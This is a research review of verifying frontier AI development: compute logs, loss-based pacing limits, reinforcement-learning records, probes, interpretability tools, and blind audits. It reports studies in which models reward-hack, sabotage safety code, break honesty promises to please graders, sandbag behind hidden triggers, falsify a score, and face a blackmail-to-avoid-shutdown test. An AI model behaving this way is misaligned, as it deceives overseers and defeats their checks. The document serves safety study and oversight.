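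A satellite image could not have settled either case, because knowing a building's capacity isn't enough to work out how much of it was used for one model. The cloud companies that rent chips to Anthropic could at least use their invoices to calculate an upper limit on that amount.

The computing needed for any fixed level of capability also falls over time, as developers find better training methods and data. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If a capability takes $C_0$ today, then after $t$ years it takes

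$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{\,t}} .$$

In two years the requirement falls by a factor of 36. The table applies this to the $10^{26}$ run, using the same chips and the present ratio of power to computing at Google's Omaha site:

| | Training computing | Chips needed for 30 days | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $10^{26}$ FLOP | 100,000 | 119 MW |
| After one year | $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | 17,000 | 20 MW |
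| After two years | $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | 2,800 | 3.3 MW |

An analyst could hardly miss a new 119-megawatt site, but the smaller run's 3.3 megawatts would be a small part of the power used at many existing sites. Its chips would also be a tiny part of the world's stock, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. The smaller run is also harder to rule out with the registry method. At the site with 20,000 chips, inspectors would have to account for about 99% of the year's chip-hours, even if they assumed only 40% utilisation.

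These figures depend heavily on the estimated rate of efficiency improvement. If efficiency improved only threefold a year, the run would still need about 11,000 chips after two years. Improvement may not continue at its past rate or apply equally to every capability.

backslashN, a pseudonymous forum user, called Kaplan's disclosure really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying computing, since a small, unmonitored cluster may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Nesov replied that this depends on how much computing the most dangerous capabilities need. If one of Anthropic's strongest models took $3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer who wanted to match it would still need $10^{26}$. Nesov's figures are guesses, but the point is sound. Better methods also make the largest runs more productive, so the most capable model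 at any moment may still need a very large cluster, while last year's best becomes much easier to reproduce out of sight.

Training is also only part of what makes a system capable. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) points out that a model can do better by reasoning for longer or trying a problem many times, and that tools and memory can turn a modest model into a powerful agent. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass might take only $10^{24}$ in one that does more computation on each question. A cloud provider would record this extra computation as use of a finished model. If someone compressed the model to run on a home computer, the computation would not appear in any provider's records.

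### Why computing is still worth counting

Kaplan considers computing perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and now also to run the AI agents that do some of the research. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that a country with more computing can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. Parrack says the United States has about nine times as much computing as China.

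Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this relationship, in which the rate of software progress $P$ depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and on research computing $K$:

$$P \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45} .$$

Doubling the computing with the same labour would make progress about 37% faster. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had estimated that AI itself caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more chips, and that allowing for this brings AI's share below half. The equation's exponents are assumptions, though he says his main conclusion doesn't depend on this equation.

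Computing is also easier to count than the other inputs to research. Chips are physical objects that somebody has to buy, house and power, whereas a better training method may be known only to a few employees. A company's total research computing may therefore be a better guide to the pace of AI research than the computing used for any one model. The total remains informative even when a model takes less computing to train, because the company can use the spare chips for more experiments.

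### Logs of what the computing is for

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies keep logs from which outsiders could learn this total. A company would record the GPU-hours, GPU type and time of every job on its chips. Research entries would also name the job's owner and identify its code and datasets. Entries for the use of finished models would include the model, the number of tokens, the account and, unless the company had promised the customer not to keep it, the conversation.

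The company would convert the hours to a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, after which an independent auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen illustrate this with two invented disclosures. The second is from a company that has deliberately slowed its work on capabilities:

| Use of computing | Ordinary company | Company that has slowed down |
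|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows together fall from 66% to 20%. Under Tadepalli's formula, that cut would slow software progress to about 58% of its previous rate if the company's total computing and research labour stayed the same. The actual slowdown would probably be greater, because AI agents that work on capabilities also run on chips in those rows.

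The detailed entries would reveal more about alignment than the published percentages. Each monitoring entry would identify the work being monitored, so an auditor could calculate what share of the company's internal AI use was monitored. Research entries would identify any agent that started a job, and any further jobs and agents it launched. If chip telemetry revealed an unapproved training run, investigators could use these entries to find out whether an employee or a model had started it. The hours don't measure quality, so a company could nearly triple its spending on misuse classifiers and still have bad ones.

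Sorting research by purpose is difficult because the same experiment, such as training a model to follow instructions more faithfully, can make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen would count any work that benefits capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also improved safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also prefer overcounting capabilities work to undercounting it, since companies would otherwise have a reason to relabel their work. Under such rules, the 4% for other research in the first disclosure would be a poor measure of a company's safety work, because much of that work could be in the 64%.

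Dean and Larsen don't think basic logging would be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misreport. They think stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. In the blog version of *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any given detail of the plan. An error of 6% would hardly affect a check on whether capabilities work had fallen from two thirds of total compute to a fifth. At a company with a million H100-equivalents, however, 6% is 60,000 chips, enough to complete a $10^{26}$ FLOP training run in about seven weeks.

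## Training pipelines: loss, data, rewards and saved versions

The compute logs that Dean and Larsen propose would record which code and datasets each research job used. The training pipeline contains the code and datasets themselves, along with everything a run produces.

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the software feeds the model a very large body of text and code, called the corpus, and adjusts the weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next token. The developer can record every document in the corpus, along with its source, the filters it passed and its place in the training order. The software also tracks how the model's prediction error falls during the run.

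Post-training turns this predictor into an assistant or agent. Some of it involves showing the model good answers, but much of it is now reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The developer can keep the tasks, the grader's code, the scores and a transcript of every attempt, including the model's written reasoning. During both stages, engineers save checkpoints, mainly to resume a run after a fault, but a researcher can also use them to test the model as it was at an earlier point.

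### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts held-out text, meaning text that the developer kept out of the training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model receives "I really like", and the software looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate" as the next token. If that was 20%, the token's loss is $-\ln 0.2$, or about 1.6. If it was 50%, the loss is about 0.7. For a text of $T$ tokens, the loss is the average:

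$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

where $x_t$ is the token that actually came next and $p$ is the probability the model gave it. Developers also call $L$ log-perplexity, because perplexity is $e^{L}$. Its inverse, $e^{-L}$, is easier to picture: it is the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token.

Developers rarely publish the loss of their leading models. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did so in November 2026. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most of what modern AI can do comes from training a good predictor on a very large corpus, and that later methods mostly harness those abilities. He therefore wants developers to use loss to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*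 (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47%.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, examines the loss curve for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. It fits the curve with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, or 7.1 times as fast. If the later rate continued, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in less than five months. But the steeper line covers only about nine months of releases, so a few models largely determine its slope.

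Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved a great deal. He concludes that nearly all of the improvement came from post-training and the move to models that reason before they answer.

Mowshowitz also reports doubts about the measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that its held-out sample is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, which Mowshowitz thinks possible but unlikely. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The published values may not correct for this change, which could distort the comparison between older and newer models. It would not explain a sudden acceleration in 2026 unless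 OpenAI had changed the tokeniser again.

### A limit based on loss

Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and to cross each one only when they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes his prediction that further transformative capabilities will appear at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, where the typical probability of the right token reaches one half. Pachocki doesn't know what those capabilities will be, but he expects current alignment audits to work less well on such models.

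Kaplan replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool because it can predict how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and act as assistants.

Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the cases Kaplan used. They compare loss with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many benchmarks into one number. The last column shows the scores that Epoch AI publishes on its own version:

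| Model | Pretraining loss | Score, Anthropic's version | Score, Epoch AI's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 | 129 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | nearly equal for all three Sonnets | 130 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 | 141.8 |

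("Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is a common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores about ten points higher. That gap is unlikely to be noise, since Epoch AI's 90% intervals for the two models (134.9–139.4 and 145.3–148.5) do not overlap. The difference between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 is less certain, because the interval for 3.6 runs from 129.9 to 138.7. According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a minimum for a model's capability but not a maximum. He also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards smaller pretrained models with heavier, and possibly less safe, post-training.

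Pachocki anticipated part of this objection. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that his post names: comparing laboratories, connecting loss to actionable evaluations, progress outside pretraining, and not knowing how low loss can go. The disagreement is therefore largely about how far post-training can go without better pretrained models. Larsen and colleagues think post-training could plausibly produce a superhuman AI researcher from today's pretrained models. If so, a limit on loss would not prevent the outcome that most worries its supporters.

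They still favour the limit because it would slow some progress and set a standard that others could extend. They worry most that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit lapsed. Kaplan's alternative, as Faisal describes it, combines a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

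### Why laboratories' losses are not comparable

Loss is an average per token, and developers cut text into tokens differently. Playcode, a company that sells a coding tool, measured one computer program with several tokenisers. Playcode's *The Same TypeScript Costs 73% More Tokens on Claude Than GPT* gives 681 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5 models and 1,178 for Anthropic's newest tokeniser. Suppose an OpenAI model had a loss of 0.90 on that file. Its total loss would be $681 \times 0.90 \approx 613$. An Anthropic model that predicted the whole file equally well would have the same total, spread over more tokens:

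$$\frac{613}{1{,}178} \approx 0.52 .$$

The models would be equally good predictors, but the Anthropic model would appear far ahead. Davidmanheim points out that a limit on loss per token would therefore constrain Anthropic much sooner than OpenAI. He adds that several people quickly replied that the adjustment isn't hard. For example, dividing the total loss by the number of characters would give both models about 0.21.

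The choice of text is harder to correct for. Each developer measures loss on its own data, and a model trained on more code will usually do better on code, whatever its general ability. Faisal reports Kaplan's view that only the shapes of OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss curves are comparable, not their heights. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. They are more concerned that a company could worsen its measured loss without making the model much weaker. To catch this, auditors would have to read the pretraining code and datasets, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out any hidden abilities.

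### Loss and a model's aims

A better measurement of loss would still give no information about alignment. The corpus contains honest advice and fraudulent letters, and a good predictor gives high probability to the next token in both. A developer could also post-train one copy of a pretrained model to admit its mistakes and another to hide them. Both copies would have the same pretraining loss, since the developer measured it before they diverged.

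Even a loss measured after post-training would hardly register rare misconduct. Suppose two models give identical predictions except on one token in a million, where one gives the right token a probability of 50% and the other 0.1%. Their average losses differ by

$$10^{-6} \times \ln\frac{0.5}{0.001} \approx 0.000006,$$

which would not show up in losses given to three decimal places. If that one token decides whether the financial firm's assistant makes an unauthorised transfer, the difference matters very much to the client.

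### Reward hacking

Records from reinforcement learning are more informative about conduct, because they include what the model did and what it earned for it. Training adjusts the weights $w$ to raise the expected reward,

$$J(w) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_w(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big],$$

where $x$ is a task, $y$ is an attempt at it, $\pi_w(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model makes that attempt, and $r$ is the grader's score. The developer actually wants attempts that do the task well, and nobody can compute how well every attempt does that. The grader's score is a proxy for it. Reward hacking is earning a high score without doing the task. A coding model whose grader runs a set of tests might, for instance, write a program that gives the right answers to those tests and no others.

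The reward curve can't show whether a model is cheating, because it rises whether the model is getting better at the task or at getting high scores from the grader. People can find cheating by reading transcripts or running software that searches them for it. Reading transcripts works best when the cheating is visible in the attempt, and less well when the model does what the developer wants only because the grader happens to reward it.

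*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., Anthropic, 2025) found that reward hacking can lead to wider misconduct. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks where the cheating worked. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to reason deceptively about its goals and cooperate with malicious requests, although nobody had rewarded it for either. When tested on a task from a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

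The misconduct increased sharply when the model learned to cheat during training, so a developer who tested saved checkpoints could have found when the change occurred. Later safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved in some agentic tasks. The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment doesn't establish how often this happens in ordinary training. But it gives developers a reason to take cheating on coding tasks seriously.

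Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting greatly weakened the link between cheating and other misconduct. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) notes later evidence that this remedy is partial and can still lead to unwanted behaviour.

### Comparing checkpoints of one run

Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and Apollo Research, studied whether RL teaches a model reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. When the grader rewards exactly what the developer intends, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one act alike. They therefore changed the model's beliefs so that pleasing the grader required different actions from pleasing someone else.

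The researchers taught the model each belief through invented documents. For each belief they generated about 4,600 memos, articles, textbook passages and similar texts, some ten million tokens in all, describing a world in which the belief was true. They trained the model on these as if they were ordinary pretraining text. For example, one copy of a checkpoint learned that the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another, while a second copy learned the reverse. The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no example to imitate.

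The researchers didn't put the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve such an odd claim, or think it was a test and act as it thought the evaluator wanted. They needed the second party because, in earlier trials, models that learned only what one party liked often inferred that the others liked it too.

If $R(G_f, D_{\neg f})$ is how often the model uses style $f$ when the grader $G$ prefers it and the other party $D$ prefers the alternative, the gap is

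$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the rates to log-odds, $\ln\frac{R}{1-R}$, because a rate close to 0% or 100% has little room to move. To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

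They then applied it to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 with no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones on average, though the trend was stronger in some evaluations than in others. When the conflict was between two parties other than the grader, the model's preference changed little. This suggests that RL made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to any party whose wishes it had read about.

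Another test gave the model a choice between keeping a promise of honesty and breaking it to finish a coding task. Each checkpoint faced it after learning one of two beliefs:

| | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

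The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The later checkpoint's rate of 9% would look excellent on an ordinary honesty test, but it depended on a belief about the grader. When that belief was reversed, the same checkpoint broke its promise in most trials. Højmark and colleagues also found that a version of gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests responded much more to the grader than the original did, with an average shift of 86 percentage points compared with 33.

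The evidence comes mainly from one training run and from coding tasks. The version of o3 that OpenAI sold also had safety training, so the rates don't describe that product. An unnoticed difference between the sets of documents may have favoured the grader, though that wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew during the run. Some models recognised the set-up as a test and chose the user's preference because they thought evaluators would reward it. In such cases the method could misclassify a reward-seeking model as aligned.

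Within those limits, the experiment avoids part of Santos-Grueiro's problem, because models that behave identically in one test can behave differently once an experimenter changes their beliefs. But the experimenter must be able to train copies of the model and needs saved checkpoints to see how the tendency developed. A customer who can only query the finished model can't repeat the comparison.

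### Whether the data predicts the conduct

A developer can inspect training data before the model learns from it and reliably find some problems, such as private records, instructions for making weapons or copies of questions from a later evaluation. It is much harder to predict how the data will change the model's behavior.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through training data that appears unrelated to it. They instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything that was not a plain list of numbers, they trained a student, a second copy of the original model, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student chose the owl more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before the training. In other trials, a student picked up misaligned behaviour from a misaligned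 teacher's numbers, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations.

The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models, which suggests that the numbers carried no hidden message that any reader could decode. A simplified calculation shows what may happen instead. Let both models start from the same weights $w_0$, and suppose that the trait amounts to a small change $u$ in the teacher's weights. On an input $x$, the two models' outputs then differ by about $J_x u$, where the matrix $J_x$ gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the output. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

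$$s = \eta\, J_x^{\top} J_x u, \qquad \text{and so} \qquad s \cdot u = \eta\,\lVert J_x u \rVert^2 \ge 0,$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The student's change never points away from the teacher's, whatever $x$ is about. Imitating the teacher on numbers can therefore also move the student towards the teacher's opinion of owls. The calculation covers only one small step and doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass on, which is why the experiments were necessary.

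The origin of a dataset is as important to an inspector as its content. A list of numbers may be harmless as training data if a person or an unrelated model wrote it, but harmful if it came from a misaligned model built from the same base model as the one being trained. Developers often train models on text that other models generated, so a record of which model wrote each dataset would give inspectors valuable evidence that they can't get by reading the data.

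The effect of training data also depends on the model trained on it. Højmark and colleagues gave an earlier and a later checkpoint the same kinds of documents about honesty, and the resulting gap was 16 points in one and 78 in the other. Someone who read only the documents could not have predicted that difference. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic found in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Developers therefore still have to test a model after training it on data that passed inspection.

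### What outsiders receive

OpenAI and Anthropic have published loss curves. OpenAI measured its curve on held-out text from its private code, so readers can't recompute the values and have to rely on the company's report. Developers normally keep the corpus, the graders and the complete transcripts private. Apollo's researchers were able to study intermediate checkpoints of o3 because they were working with OpenAI. Other researchers can read the results but can't rerun the experiment on those checkpoints.

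Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes a plan to embed evaluators from several outside organisations in the company. The evaluators would have access to systems and data comparable to that of Anthropic's internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, monitor key measurements and report incidents.

METR's recent work at Anthropic suggests how much of this evidence might reach the public. For the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff had extensive access and could freely publish their highest-level conclusions about risk. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers advance faster. METR could disclose that redactions had been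 made and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

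## Weights and activations: what can be read inside a model

Outsiders can sometimes obtain a model's weights even if they never see the developer's training records. They can then run the model on any input, compare it with other versions and train it further.

### What a file of weights shows

A model's size is the easiest thing to read. At two bytes per weight, a model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes. The file also stores the shape of every matrix, from which an engineer can work out most of the architecture, including the number and width of the layers. Neither size nor architecture reliably indicates capability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind test in which the organisers padded a model of 8 billion weights with layers that did nothing. The auditors expected more from a model of the padded size and found its ordinary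 mistakes suspicious.

Someone with two versions of a model can subtract one from the other to see which weights changed and by how much. The pattern can also reveal how the change came about. A cheap and common way to adjust a model is a low-rank adapter, which leaves the original $d \times d$ matrix $W$ alone and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W' = W + BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. With $d = 8{,}192$ and $r = 64$, training adjusts about one million numbers instead of 67 million. The difference $W' - W$ then has a rank of at most 64, which an inspector can check with standard software.

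*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used adapters to give Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, hidden behaviors such as flattering its users. An inspector with the original Llama could detect the adapter by subtracting the original weights from the modified ones, but the difference might look much the same if the adapter had instead improved the model's French.

An individual weight has no meaning that an inspector could look up. Consider a block of a network that computes $W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. If the matrix $P$ puts the block's internal units in a different order, then

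$$W_2 P^{\top}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x)$$

for every input $x$. The two files hold the same numbers in different places, and the two models behave identically. What a weight does depends on the other weights and on the input, so investigators run the model and study its activations. Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that whoever trains certain simple networks can plant a fault that no efficient inspection of the network and its training data will find, provided that certain lattice problems used in cryptography are hard, which is widely believed but unproven.

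### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. The auditors in Taylor and colleagues' test built probes for deception, in four steps:

1. They chose labelled examples. The model received an instruction to play an honest or a dishonest character, followed by a true or false statement. The label $y$ was 1 for dishonest and 0 for honest.
2. They ran the model on each example and recorded its activations at one point in the network, a list of several thousand numbers $h$.
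3. They fitted a formula that turns $h$ into a probability, $p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The usual method chooses $w$ and $b$ to minimise $-\sum [\,y \ln p + (1-y)\ln(1-p)\,]$, which penalises confident mistakes most.
4. They tested the probe on examples it had not been fitted to.

A probe that passes the last step shows that the activations contain information about the label, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. It may still have learned something other than deception. Suppose one number in $h$, called $a$, tracks deception, and another, $c$, tracks whether the model is playing a part. If $a = c$ in every training example, then

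$$w_1 a + w_2 c = (w_1 + w_2)\,a,$$

so the training data can't distinguish a probe that reads deception from one that reads play-acting. The two would disagree about a model that deceived its users without any instruction to play a part. In the audit, the deception probes gave high scores to harmless double negatives.

A model may also carry information that has little effect on its answers. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) examined probes for hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It reports that shifting the activations did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested. In all but the smallest models, the confidence visible in the model's output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. The probe's remaining advantage was that it could raise a warning before the model had written anything.

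### Probes in production

A company that wants to stop a dangerous answer benefits from a warning that is early and inexpensive. Having a second language model read all traffic can double the cost of a service, whereas a probe reuses activations that the first model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that led to probes in the public versions of Gemini. These probes are used to detect prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks.

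Long prompts were the hardest for probes to classify. A simple probe scores every token and takes the average. If 20 tokens in a prompt score 5 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.5 for a prompt of 200 tokens and 0.005 for one of 20,000, although the request is equally harmful. Kramár and colleagues designed probes that take the highest score instead of the average, and these worked better on long prompts.

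They also combined a probe with a language model. The probe decides the clear cases, and the language model reads only the cases with middling scores. One such combination made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. None of this significantly reduced the success of attackers who adapted to the monitor. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) still lists problems that keep probes from wide adoption, including the computing overhead of scoring every token and the difficulty of distinguishing attacks on a system from efforts to defend it.

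These probes are meant to detect misuse by the user, so a low score doesn't mean Gemini itself is honest. Taylor found that companies were starting to use simple probes in production, but that more advanced ways of reading activations were still too immature for broad safety-critical use.

### Feature dictionaries and descriptions in words

A probe finds only what someone thought to look for. Feature dictionaries, which researchers usually build with a network called a sparse autoencoder, start without a question. The autoencoder learns a large set of directions $d_i$ and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

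$$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \qquad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Researchers then label each direction, or feature, by reading the texts on which its $f_i$ is largest. These labels can be suggestive, but they are not conclusive. Taylor and colleagues applied a dictionary to sandbagging models and found features for hedging and programming errors. But on the same tests, the ordinary Llama model's most active feature was labeled as refusing unethical requests, though the model had refused nothing.

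Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the activations at one point would alter what the model is likely to say later, averaged over many texts. For a given activation, it lists words that the model is disposed to use but may never write. When Claude Opus 4.6 falsified a performance score during a pre-release audit, the list included "manipulation" as the model wrote the false figures.

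In another test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and the model never blackmailed the executive. When the researchers suppressed those patterns, it sometimes did. This suggests that its good conduct depended partly on evaluation awareness. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic commissioned, suggests that part of the effect may arise just because suppressing a pattern stops the model from writing certain words, which changes what it writes next.

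The reviewer expects the lens to miss some concepts and raise false alarms. A commenter on the review tested the lens on an open model that followed hints without saying so. As a detector, the lens scored 0.746 against 0.690 for a simple word-count method, a smaller lead than the commenter had required in advance. The test did not produce the expected false alarms.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train one copy of a model to describe an activation in English and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. If $z$ is the description and $R(z)$ the reconstruction, training minimises

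$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 .$$

Training favours informative descriptions because vague ones produce poor reconstructions. After training, the pairs recovered 60–80% of the variation in the activations. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French hardly harmed the reconstruction, which suggests that the two copies had not developed a private code.

The descriptions often contain invented details. One included a quotation, "Wearing my white jacket", that was not in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a claim about what the model was thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than specifics, and that claims were more reliable when they recurred over several tokens.

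The most important claims concern evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of it on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and on less than 1% of real conversations. The signs became rarer when researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they pushed the activations towards evaluation awareness. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that an internal state that recorded only that a prompt looked artificial would respond to these changes in the same way. The 26% figure is therefore better evidence that the model distinguishes tests from ordinary use than that it believes it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro's argument requires only that the model distinguishes them.

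Such tools can also reveal information that isn't in the input, although critics suspect that they only paraphrase it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test of twelve models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. The descriptions gave the word at 14–27% of positions, even though it didn't appear in the prompts that asked for the secret. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a method for describing how a retrained model's activations differ from the original's. The method also recovered the secret word for most models, but it was worse than the best existing methods at detecting broader misalignment.

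### The hidden-objective audit

Blind audits test whether investigators can use such tools when they don't know the answer. In March 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic published one in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They had trained a model to get high scores from reward models, the software graders used in reinforcement learning, and to hide this goal.

According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused a version of this model based on Claude Haiku 3.5, the pretraining corpus included documents about a fictional Oxford paper that listed 52 biases reward models supposedly shared. Some were innocuous, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes, while others were harmful, such as a bias against advising people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason.

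Four teams examined the original model without knowing what was wrong with it. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the three teams with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This is good evidence for giving auditors more access, but it doesn't show whether the weights or the data mattered more.

Later experiments, in which AI agents did the auditing, suggest that the data mattered more. A feature dictionary helped the agents only when researchers had built it from text that included the invented documents, so it may have worked mainly as a way to search the training data. Agents that could search the pretraining corpus directly often found the Oxford paper almost at once. Agents that also had access to the later training data did worse, because they wrongly assumed that the fault had arisen there and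 searched that data instead.

According to Anthropic, agents with the new tool, which describes activations in words, identified the hidden motive without the data in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents with other tools. The result depended on which part of the network the activations came from. Descriptions from a tool trained on a later part included individual biases but not the motive that connected them.

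### The sandbagging audit

The UK AI Security Institute's audit (Taylor et al., December 2025) also measured false alarms. A red team prepared five models. Two sandbagged on at least one test unless a hidden trigger appeared in the prompt, so the organisers could verify that the models had the ability. The other three were harmless, though two had odd habits, such as switching languages mid-reasoning.

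A blue team of three or four people then had to identify the sandbaggers. It had 160 person-hours for a phase in which it could read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, and 80 more for a phase in which it could also train the models. The table gives the probability it assigned to each model's being a sandbagger:

| Model | Truth | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tests | 25% | 96% |
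| Oak | Sandbagged on one test | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Harmless | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Harmless | 91% | 49% |
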